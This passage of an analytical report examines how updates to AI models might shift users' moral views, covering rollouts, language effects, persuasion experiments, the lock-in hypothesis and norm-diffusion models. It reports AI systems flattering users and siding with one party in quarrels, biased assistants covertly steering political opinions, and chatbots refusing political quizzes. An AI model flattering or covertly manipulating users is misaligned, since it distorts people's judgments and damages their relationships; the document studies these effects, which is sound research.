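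OpenAI sometimes staggers releases by country too. Mediasat reports that subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland could not use dots until December. But dots are software agents that act on a user's behalf, and companies may have legal or commercial reasons to delay an agent that don't apply to a new version of a chat model.

Software companies also commonly send a change to a small percentage of accounts first, then widen the release if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4o this way. Even a trial on 1 percent of ChatGPT's users involves about 12 million people. A trial that large could easily reveal a small change in moral answers if someone measured the answers as well as how much users liked them.

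Even after a release is complete, users are seldom all on one version. During a week in December 2025, about 60 percent of Claude conversations involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the newsletter theslowai. An update to that model alone would not have affected the other 40 percent. Routers can also split a single conversation between versions.

People who stay with an older model receive the new answers when the company withdraws it. After the protests of August 2025, paying users who preferred GPT-4o could keep it until February 2026. They received the new answers six months after everyone else, so the timing of the change for all users can't be determined from release dates alone.

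Products built on pinned model versions can lag much longer. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, whose study of moral judgments appears below, could still query GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's programming interface after GPT-5 had replaced that generation of models in ChatGPT. A company with a counselling app built on the older model could have kept giving users that model's moral answers throughout. It is hard to say how many people use such products, because OpenAI's usage data, which now run to September 2026, cover only ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

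### Why two users of one version get different answers

ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, choose a personality setting, and let the assistant remember facts from earlier conversations. If the models follow the Model Spec's rule that only an explicit request changes their neutrality, a user remembered as a regular churchgoer should get an answer about abortion that differs from other users' answers only in tone. A user whose custom instructions say "always give me your own opinion" has made an explicit request, so a change to the neutral default may not affect them.

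A business that builds on a model can change the answers for all its users at once. *Ansari* (2026) describes an Islamic assistant that has its own system prompt and answers from religious texts. It had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026, and people can also reach it from inside other assistants, including Claude. Someone who asks Claude about inheritance might get an answer based on Ansari's sources and instructions, and an update to Claude's default would affect that answer less. Ansari handles about 290 conversations a day, far fewer than ChatGPT.

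Claude's answers depend heavily on what the user says, especially in personal disputes. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed too readily or praised too much, in 9 percent of all requests for guidance, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when the user pushed back against Claude's first answer and 9 percent when the user didn't. One common failure was to agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. If two brothers each described the same quarrel to Claude, each could come away thinking he was right.

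Answers also vary by language. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions worded identically in two international surveys, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They asked each question ten times in each language the surveys had used and averaged the answers. The questions ask respondents to rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and accepting a bribe from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

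They then built a score for each country by weighting its languages. For example, Switzerland's score was about 70 percent German, 25 percent French and 5 percent Italian. To measure how far apart two countries were, they squared the difference on each question, averaged the squares and took the square root. They did this once with the model's answers and once with the survey data.

The model's answers differed substantially between languages but did not reproduce the differences between countries. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also generally showed smaller differences between Western and non-Western countries than the surveys did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's scores varied much less between countries than people's did, and clustered around values typical of the West. Its answers were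 against bribery and tax evasion in almost every country. Its scores on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

Some of this convergence comes from the method. Egypt, Iraq, Morocco and Tunisia all have Arabic as their only survey language, so the model's scores are the same for all four, however much their publics disagree. A real user in Tunis might add details that a survey question leaves out. The study also covers only one older model, and the instruction to reply only with a number prevents the balanced answer that OpenAI asks for. Even so, the study suggests that an update could change an answer in one language but not in another, which comparing versions only in English would miss.

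Answers that draw on a web search also vary with what the search returns that day. OpenAI left web search out of its political bias test because search involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources.

### How alike rival assistants are

The evidence suggests that rival assistants have similar general moral outlooks but respond differently to particular questions. Someone who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's may therefore find a different view.

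The 21 models in Kirgis's study of moral foundations came from several companies but tended to differ from American opinion in the same direction. Without xAI's consumer instructions, Grok answered political questions much as ChatGPT and Gemini did. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots other than Grok had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

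The same Brookings study also found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes that other chatbots completed. This doesn't show that the chatbots differ in the same way on abortion or euthanasia. But for a user, getting a refusal is very different from getting an opinion, even if the underlying models have similar leanings.

Companies' models can also change in different ways even when their outlooks are similar. In August 2025, updates to Claude and ChatGPT shifted their scores on a test of moral reasoning in opposite directions. Each update changes only one company's answers, so a user who asks two assistants may notice a disagreement that was not there the week before.

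### How many answers one update might change

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. The figures for questions and flipped answers are assumptions, chosen for illustration. Suppose that all 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users get a new version, that 1 in 1,000 of them asks an affected question in a given week, and that the update flips the answer in 20 percent of replies. The number of changed replies is then

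1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.20 = 240,000 a week.

Because the three numbers are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the result.

| Change from the starting case | Changed replies a week |
|---|---|
| None | 240,000 |
| Only 100 million paying users get the update | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 users asks | 24,000 |
| 1 in 100 users asks | 2,400,000 |
| The update flips 5 percent of replies | 60,000 |
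| The update reverses every reply | 1,200,000 |
| 100 million users, 1 in 10,000 asks, 5 percent flip | 500 |

The share of users who ask is the most uncertain input. A rate of 1 in 1,000 seems plausible for a single topic such as euthanasia, but is probably too low for all the moral questions people ask about their families and partners. The 20 percent figure is large compared with the shifts of about 5 points that researchers measured between versions in 2025. But those shifts were in scores rather than verdicts, and some Grok answers reversed completely.

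"Flips" here means a net change. If a model approved of assisted dying in 70 percent of replies before an update and 50 percent afterwards, the net change is 20 points. But replies also vary by chance within one version, so nobody could identify a particular user whose answer the update changed. The 240,000 is the number of extra replies on one side of the question each week.

Anthropic's work on relationship advice allows a rough estimate with fewer assumed numbers. Of all Claude conversations, 6 percent sought guidance, and 12 percent of those were about relationships. About a quarter of the replies about relationships were sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationships, in a test using real conversations where earlier versions had flattered the user. If that halving held in ordinary use, the new version would change about 1 in 8 replies about relationships,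 or roughly 1 in 1,100 of all conversations. Most people would welcome the change, but it still alters how an assistant judges who is at fault in a quarrel.

Researchers have scaled up rates like these before. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, and about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort their picture of reality. The Decoder reports that extrapolating from the study to ChatGPT, which then had more than 800 million weekly users, gave about 76,000 affected conversations a day.

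That extrapolation assumes that people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about the same things, which is doubtful. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming accounted for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. The calculation of 240,000 replies avoids this problem only because its rate is an assumption and doesn't come from Claude data.

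A staged release lowers the number of changed replies only during the rollout. If OpenAI released the new version evenly over two weeks, about 60,000 replies would change in the first week and 180,000 in the second. From the third week, 240,000 would change each week until the company changed the model again.

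## Whether people's moral judgments follow the answers they get

An update that changed 240,000 replies a week would change people's moral views only if readers accepted what the replies said. Experiments on this assign the answers at random, so a large difference between the groups afterwards must come from the answers. The assistants in most of these experiments pushed harder than ChatGPT does by default, so the results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary answer.

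### Advice on moral dilemmas

The first experiments used models that are now out of date. In 2023 Krügel and colleagues showed people advice that ChatGPT had written beforehand on the trolley problem, the question of whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several others. ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent, and people's judgments tended to move toward whichever version they saw. That year Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with help from an opinionated model affected the writers' own views.

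*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used dilemmas that people might really ask an assistant about, since few people ever have to sacrifice a stranger. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. They marked on a 100-point slider what the person should do. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD.

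People who read selfish advice ended up about 13 points closer to the selfish option than people who read generous advice. It made no detectable difference whether they thought a philosopher or ChatGPT had written the advice, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma before and after the advice, and their answers moved by 18.5 points on average. That figure is probably too high for moral advice in general, because Landes and colleagues used only two dilemmas, which they chose because the advice had shifted people's answers to them in the first experiment. In that experiment, advice that people thought came from ChatGPT made a significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas. The second experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the movement may be people placing a slider slightly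 differently the second time.

The same experiment tested whether an assistant's record matters. Before the dilemma, some participants talked to a version of the assistant that gave useless advice, such as telling someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower than the version that gave good advice, yet its moral advice influenced their judgments just as much. In a third experiment, recommendations without reasons persuaded people as well as those with good reasons, though absurd reasons may have weakened the effect.

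Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge an assistant's responses one at a time and defer when the advice seems good enough. If they are right, having seen an assistant make mistakes does little to protect users against a slanted answer from its next version.

Other experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond British participants and a single kind of dilemma. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a model argued against the answers people had given to two versions of the trolley problem. About 32 percent reversed their judgment on one version and 37 percent on the other. However, assistants don't usually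 argue against whatever the user believes, and OpenAI's rules prohibit ChatGPT from doing so unless the user asks.

### Assistants built around a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to the situation of an update in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, because they gave people the same model with different principles. They built two assistants from GPT-4o: a deontological one that treated some acts as wrong whatever good they might do, and a utilitarian one that favoured whatever produced the most well-being overall.

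In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas three times, first alone, then a week later after discussing each dilemma with their assigned assistant, and then alone again two weeks after that. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brought a better outcome, and in the other half, a similar act brought too little benefit for either theory to approve of it. Comparing the two halves let the researchers separate a person's reluctance to do harm from their concern for good outcomes.

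Each assistant strengthened the inclination that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, which are large effects for psychology. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay and take it as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But the gap shrank by about two fifths on one measure and a quarter on the other in only two weeks. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they decided with the assistant, although the researchers think two weeks was long enough to limit this.

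A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect spread to topics the assistants had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, abortion freedom, compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and firearm restrictions. The researchers estimated that the deontological assistant, by making people more reluctant to do harm, lowered agreement with ten of them and willingness to vote for all 11. The estimated reduction was 0.52 rating points for abortion freedom and 0.22 for euthanasia.

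These policies come from different sides of politics, so the result isn't a move to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that rule-based thinking makes people wary of taking part in any change that might do wrong. The utilitarian assistant also changed people's moral inclinations, but this had no detectable effect on their policy views. Both findings rest on a statistical model that estimates how much of the assistants' influence on policy views passed through moral inclinations. Those estimates would be misleading if something else affected both inclinations and policy views.

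### Flattery and quarrels

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have influenced people's moral judgments through personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of influence directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, eleven AI models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

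They then had 800 people each discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had adjusted the model to be either flattering or not. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right (25 percent higher) and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (10 percent lower) than those who talked to the other version. In a similar experiment, 804 people read about a made-up quarrel and answered as if they were the person involved. The effects were larger, about 2 points and 1.5 points, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels.

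Cheng and colleagues' later version, published in *Science* in March 2026, covers three experiments with 2,405 people and again reports that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility. Participants in the 2025 experiments gave their ratings straight after the exchange, so the results don't show how long the effect lasted or whether people who felt less like apologising went on to apologise. The experiments also had no group that thought about the quarrel without an AI, so the flattering model may have made people more sure of themselves, or the other model may have made them less sure. The lack of such a group matters less for judging an update, because an update replaces one version with another.

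Users have little reason to object to the change. Participants rated the flattering model's answers 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view.

### Biased assistants and political choices

Political experiments have used hidden instructions, much as xAI did when it edited Grok's system prompt. According to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats for two experiments with ChatGPT. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that the researchers added a hidden instruction to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", and did not tell participants that the assistant might be biased.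 People who talked to a biased version tended to shift their opinions in its direction. The biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by changing how they framed a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025).

The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Few participants would have had firm opinions about them, so the results provide little evidence about abortion, on which many people made up their minds years ago. They are more relevant to new moral questions, on which an assistant's answer may be the first view someone hears.

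Biased assistants can affect choices as well as opinions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people decided on defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values, and the framing changed the budgets they chose.

### When an assistant tries to persuade

The largest experiments have tested assistants instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group talked to ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

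The AI models shifted people's views about 14 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for random members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. Two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed how the AI had outperformed them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI.

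The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it gave people more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

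If people respond to the number of claims on each side, a model update could shift their views without making the model give a verdict. Its default answer might offer five considerations for legal euthanasia and two against, and this could move people even if every consideration were true. None of these experiments tested such lopsided answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran the longest follow-up. In September 2026 they asked 2,782 participants from the policy experiments for their views again, a median of ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, since its plausible range is 0.4 to 3.3 points.

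Effects on behaviour lasted no better. In a separate experiment, people who talked with an AI donated about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did, more than three times the increase that professional fundraisers achieved. When the researchers gave people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either the AI's effect or the fundraisers'.

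Not every effect fades this way. Landes and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Costello and colleagues used short exchanges with a model to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Corrected beliefs about facts may last better than changed attitudes to policies, though two months is also much shorter than ten months. Moral views involve both factual beliefs and attitudes, since a person's opinion on assisted dying may depend partly on what they believe about safeguards.

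Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) attributes such effects mainly to facts and evidence, and notes that studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to the person makes them much more persuasive.

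### Ordinary answers to ordinary questions

ChatGPT's default answers influence people less than any of these assistants. Nobody has told ChatGPT to persuade its users, and if it follows its Model Spec, it describes several views on euthanasia. People using it at home may also read less carefully than paid participants. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that conversations as long as the ones they used are hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

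There is less evidence on answers that aren't meant to persuade, but it suggests they can still shift opinions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people's social and political opinions shifted after they read summaries of historical events that popular chatbots produce in response to simple questions. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) calls the shifts subtle and reports that they occurred even when the information was accurate and the question neutral.

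This experiment comes closest to what an update does, because people read facts that the chatbots had selected without being asked to persuade anyone. But it concerned history, and a reader who knows little about a strike or a war is easier to sway than one who has thought about abortion for years.

| Experiment | What people received | Effect straight away | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues, 189 people | Selfish or generous advice | About 13 points out of 100 | Not measured |
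| Lyu and colleagues, 124 people | Deontological or utilitarian assistant | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| Cheng and colleagues, 800 people | Flattering or non-flattering assistant | 1 point out of 7 on being in the right | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 people | Persuasive AI or unrelated chat | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after about ten months |
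| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Persuasive AI or unrelated chat | About 21 pence in the pound | None detectable after four and a half months |

A user may ask the same assistant moral questions every week, but none of these experiments was designed to test how repeated answers on one subject affect people's views. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants took part in several sessions, but within a study each session covered a different issue. Repeated answers might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might get used to the assistant's slant and discount it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work. The question matters especially for updates because a new default stays in place until the developer changes it again.

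### The lock-in model

Over a longer period, influence could also run in both directions, because users' views shape the data that developers train on, and the trained model then shapes users' views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief, and give a mathematical model of how it would happen.

The model has N agents, one assistant and N − 1 users. They all estimate the same unknown quantity, and each takes a noisy measurement of it at every step. The users also hear the assistant's current belief, and the assistant hears every user's, but the users never hear one another. The assistant gives each user's belief a weight of λ1, and each user gives the assistant's belief a weight of λ2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own.

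The trouble comes from double counting. Suppose a user tells the assistant what she thinks, and the assistant blends her view into its own. When it answers her, she takes the answer as independent support and becomes more confident, although part of what she heard was her own opinion coming back. She then passes her higher confidence to the assistant, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by the number of users times the two degrees of trust, which gives the condition for lock-in:

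(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

If the product is below 1, each round of recycled confidence is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a constant rate. The group's early errors then outweigh everything it learns later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that its chance of reaching the truth is zero.

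With 101 agents, lock-in follows if both degrees of trust are just above 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At ChatGPT's size, much smaller values would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues warn that very large groups don't automatically meet the condition, because people trust each voice less as the group grows. For example, they say a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

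The caveat can change the result. Suppose the assistant averages its users' views, so that each user's weight is 1/(N − 1). The number of users then cancels, and the condition becomes λ2 > 1. Lock-in would require users to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves, however many users there were.

The model also leaves out things that matter for moral defaults. It has no developer, so it can't represent a company deciding to rewrite a rule or a system prompt. It assumes there is a true value to find, which many people would dispute for euthanasia, although Qiu and colleagues think a population could also converge on harmful beliefs where there is no objective truth. Its users never talk to one another, so it can't represent the influence of friends and family or the tipping points that researchers have studied in human groups.

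Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority". The agents and the authority all ran on the model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every subject, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. Because the agents were language models and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority, the simulation illustrates the mechanism but gives little idea of how strong it is among people.

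### Looking for a break at each release

The same paper contains the only analysis described here that looks for a change in users when a new version arrives. Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website that passed their messages to the models. Those models are now outdated, but the method could work with newer ones.

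They removed messages that looked automated, then used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. They arranged these in a hierarchy from broad clusters to specific concepts and focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure how varied users' messages were, the researchers took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest cluster in the concept tree that contained both. They divided the size of the whole tree by the size of that cluster, averaged the results, and rescaled the logarithm so that 0 meant all the concepts were identical and 1 meant they were unrelated. A fall in the score means that people's messages are concentrating on fewer ideas.

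They then looked for kinks, points where the trend in diversity suddenly bends. The reasoning is that most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sharp bend on the day the website switched to a new version suggests that the switch caused it. They could test three switches, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three, which Qiu and colleagues describe as "sudden but sustained drops in diversity".

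Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use the models for more things. At one of the GPT-3.5 switches, several alternative measures showed no clear fall, and one suggested a rise.

### Other explanations for the drops

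Messages could become less varied after an update without anybody's ideas changing, if the new version attracted programmers or drove away people who used the site to argue about religion. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by following the most active 1 percent of users and comparing each person's earlier and later messages, while allowing for language, time and other factors. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. On the main measure, which drew on 181 users, the result was borderline (p = 0.07). The evidence is therefore weaker in the test that best accounts for changes in the mix of users.

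The diversity of users' messages is also a poor measure of their moral opinions. Approval of euthanasia could fall from 60 percent to 40 percent without changing the variety of concepts people type, because supporters and opponents use much the same words. Users might also write about fewer subjects because a new version refuses more questions about religion, even though their beliefs have not changed.

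The extraction also added some noise, because the language model recorded related concepts as well as the ones users mentioned. In one worked example in its instructions, a user asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", and the recorded concepts include "conspiracy theory", a phrase the user didn't use.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. When the website switched versions, everyone using that model switched together, so no one's messages could show what would have happened without the switch. Qiu and colleagues point out that rival companies' releases did not coincide with the switches, but with only three dates, a change to the website or an event in the news could still have fallen close to one of them. Even if the new version did cause the drop, it could have done so by being better at certain tasks. The data do not show that the model had absorbed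 users' beliefs and repeated them back.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. They suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials on their own users, and that outside researchers could run similar trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Either approach would provide the comparison group that the current evidence lacks.

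### What an opinion survey would need to find

Qiu and colleagues looked for an abrupt change in messages rather than in survey answers, and the experiments compared people who got different answers on the same day. None of this work ties a shift in the public's moral opinions to a particular update.

An ordinary survey would struggle to detect one. Suppose an update changes ChatGPT's answer on euthanasia, 1 in 1,000 of its users asks about it each week, and each week's askers are different people. After a year about 5 percent of users would have asked. Suppose also that each of them has moved by 1.9 points out of 100, the effect that remained ten months after deliberate persuasion. ChatGPT's weekly users equal roughly 17 percent of the world's adults, so average opinion would have moved by

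0.17 × 0.052 × 1.9 ≈ 0.02 points.

If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, roughly a hundred times the estimated change in the average. Even if every ChatGPT user had asked and moved by the same amount per person, the average would have changed by only 0.3 points. A survey could therefore find no shift even if the answers had affected the people who asked.

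Researchers would have a better chance of detecting an influence if they asked the same people the same moral questions before and after a release, and recorded which assistant each person used and what they asked it. Users of a rival assistant that had not changed that month could serve as the comparison group. Companies' differing release schedules would help, because a shift that appeared only among ChatGPT's users, and only after its update, would be hard to attribute to the news.

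## How moral norms spread from person to person and place to place

Before AI assistants, people got their moral views from parents, friends, clergy and neighbours, and a new norm usually took years to spread from one group to the next. Sociologists have modelled this spread and have interviewed the same people repeatedly to see whose views change. Their work provides a comparison for cases where a developer changes an assistant's moral answers everywhere within days.

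### Thresholds

People often favour a norm but wait for others to act on it first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the share of the group that must already be acting before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the adoption of birth control. A moral example would be a doctor who privately accepts assisted dying but will say so only once a fifth of her colleagues have.

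In an example from Granovetter, 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a crowd with a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that what a group does is a poor guide to what its members want.

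To state this generally, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who are acting at step t. Everyone whose threshold is no higher than r(t) will be acting at the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r.

The model is a reason not to dismiss small influences. Suppose a new moral default lowered every threshold in the stalled crowd by one. Two people would then be willing to join a single rioter, and the riot would spread to all 100. An estimate that adds up small individual shifts, such as the one that a year of changed answers on euthanasia might move average opinion by 0.02 points, would miss this effect. But the same nudge would do nothing in a crowd where nobody had a threshold between 1 and 10, and a nudge in the opposite direction could stop a change that was about to succeed. The effect of a slight shift is therefore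 hard to predict, and not necessarily large.

Real people also follow their thresholds less exactly than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, made the chance of joining rise smoothly as the crowd approaches and passes a person's threshold, so people sometimes join too early or hold back too long. In one version, they erred about 3 percent of the time. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability and sometimes started a movement in a group with no instigator. Both effects grew with the size of the group. Among millions of people, a norm could probably spread despite one missing threshold, and a tiny nudge would seldom determine whether it did.

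### Why contested behaviour needs several sources

Granovetter's rioters can all see one another, but most people see only the people they know. News travels quickly through acquaintances who link distant circles. One villager with a cousin in the city is enough to bring word of jobs at a factory. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, showed that one such link isn't always enough. People may want confirmation from two or more sources before they take up a behaviour that is demanding, risky or controversial. Centola and Macy call the spread of such behaviour a complex contagion.

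Centola and Macy distinguish the number of sources from the number of exposures. If each contact passes on a disease with probability P, the chance of catching it after E contacts is 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if every contact is with the same person. A complex contagion requires contact with several sources, and a friend who repeats an opinion ten times is still one source. Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might need more than one. Joining a strike is worthwhile only if others join, and a strange story is easier to believe when several people tell it. Early adopters of an unpopular practice risk being shunned until others make it respectable. Excitement also builds when people gather in crowds.

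A complex contagion therefore needs several ties between two communities, which Centola and Macy call a wide bridge. A single cousin can bring news of the factory but probably can't persuade the village to accept divorce. Centola and Macy suggest this may be why social movements so often spread between neighbouring places.

Later work disagrees with this about which kinds of friendship spread a contested norm fastest, but keeps the idea that several sources usually persuade better than one. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties speed up the spread when people's decisions are noisy, so that some adopt with less reinforcement than they usually need.

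An assistant is one source, however often a person consults it, which suggests that it would rarely persuade anyone to take up a demanding or risky practice by itself. A private opinion about euthanasia is much less demanding to hold, and in experiments a single conversation has shifted such opinions, at least briefly. Someone who hears the same argument from ChatGPT, and then from a colleague who got it from ChatGPT, may also think that the two reached the same conclusion independently. If many people made this mistake, an update could supply the reinforcement that used to require several independent sources. None of the experiments on assistants described earlier tested this.

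### The committed quarter

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people that measured how large a minority must be to overturn an established convention. The researchers divided the participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, and the researchers paid them if the names matched and penalised them if not. Participants saw only their own pair's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

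The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name. When confederates made up less than 25 percent of a group, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. When they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others had switched to it. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name won out only in the group with the extra one.

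Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose whichever name would have earned them the most in recent rounds. A memory of roughly 9 to 13 rounds fitted the participants' behaviour. When the simulated people had longer memories, a larger minority was needed to change the group's choice, though still well under half.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent threshold is not universal, and earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent. Their participants were also agreeing on a name for a face, which has no moral content, and the payments strongly favoured agreement. When the researchers gave the people in their model a bias towards the old convention, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger. But that was a simulation, and a person who believes abortion is killing has much more at stake than a habit.

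An assistant that gives everyone the same answer and never gives way resembles a confederate in an experiment in some respects. Under the model of norm change, it would need to account for about a quarter of a person's recent exchanges on a subject to influence that person. That might be true of someone who discusses assisted dying mostly with ChatGPT, but probably not of many people. People also don't lose money by disagreeing with a chatbot, whereas they often face social consequences for disagreeing with friends.

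### The S-shaped adoption curve

A successful norm or product usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the share of adopters over time forms an S. Everett Rogers popularized this curve in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He called the first 2.5 percent of adopters innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, the next 34 percent the late majority, and the last 16 percent laggards. Centola and Macy note that simple and complex contagions can produce similar curves, so we can't tell from the shape how people influenced one another.

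In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, gave the curve a formula with two parameters. Each year, a share p of the people who have not yet adopted do so on their own initiative or because of advertising. A further share adopts by imitation, equal to q multiplied by the fraction of the population that has already adopted. The share of adopters after t years is then

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

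For example, if p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, adoption starts at about 3 percent a year. When half the population has adopted, imitation adds 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19, so the other half adopts at a rate of 22 percent a year, which raises the total by 11 percentage points a year.

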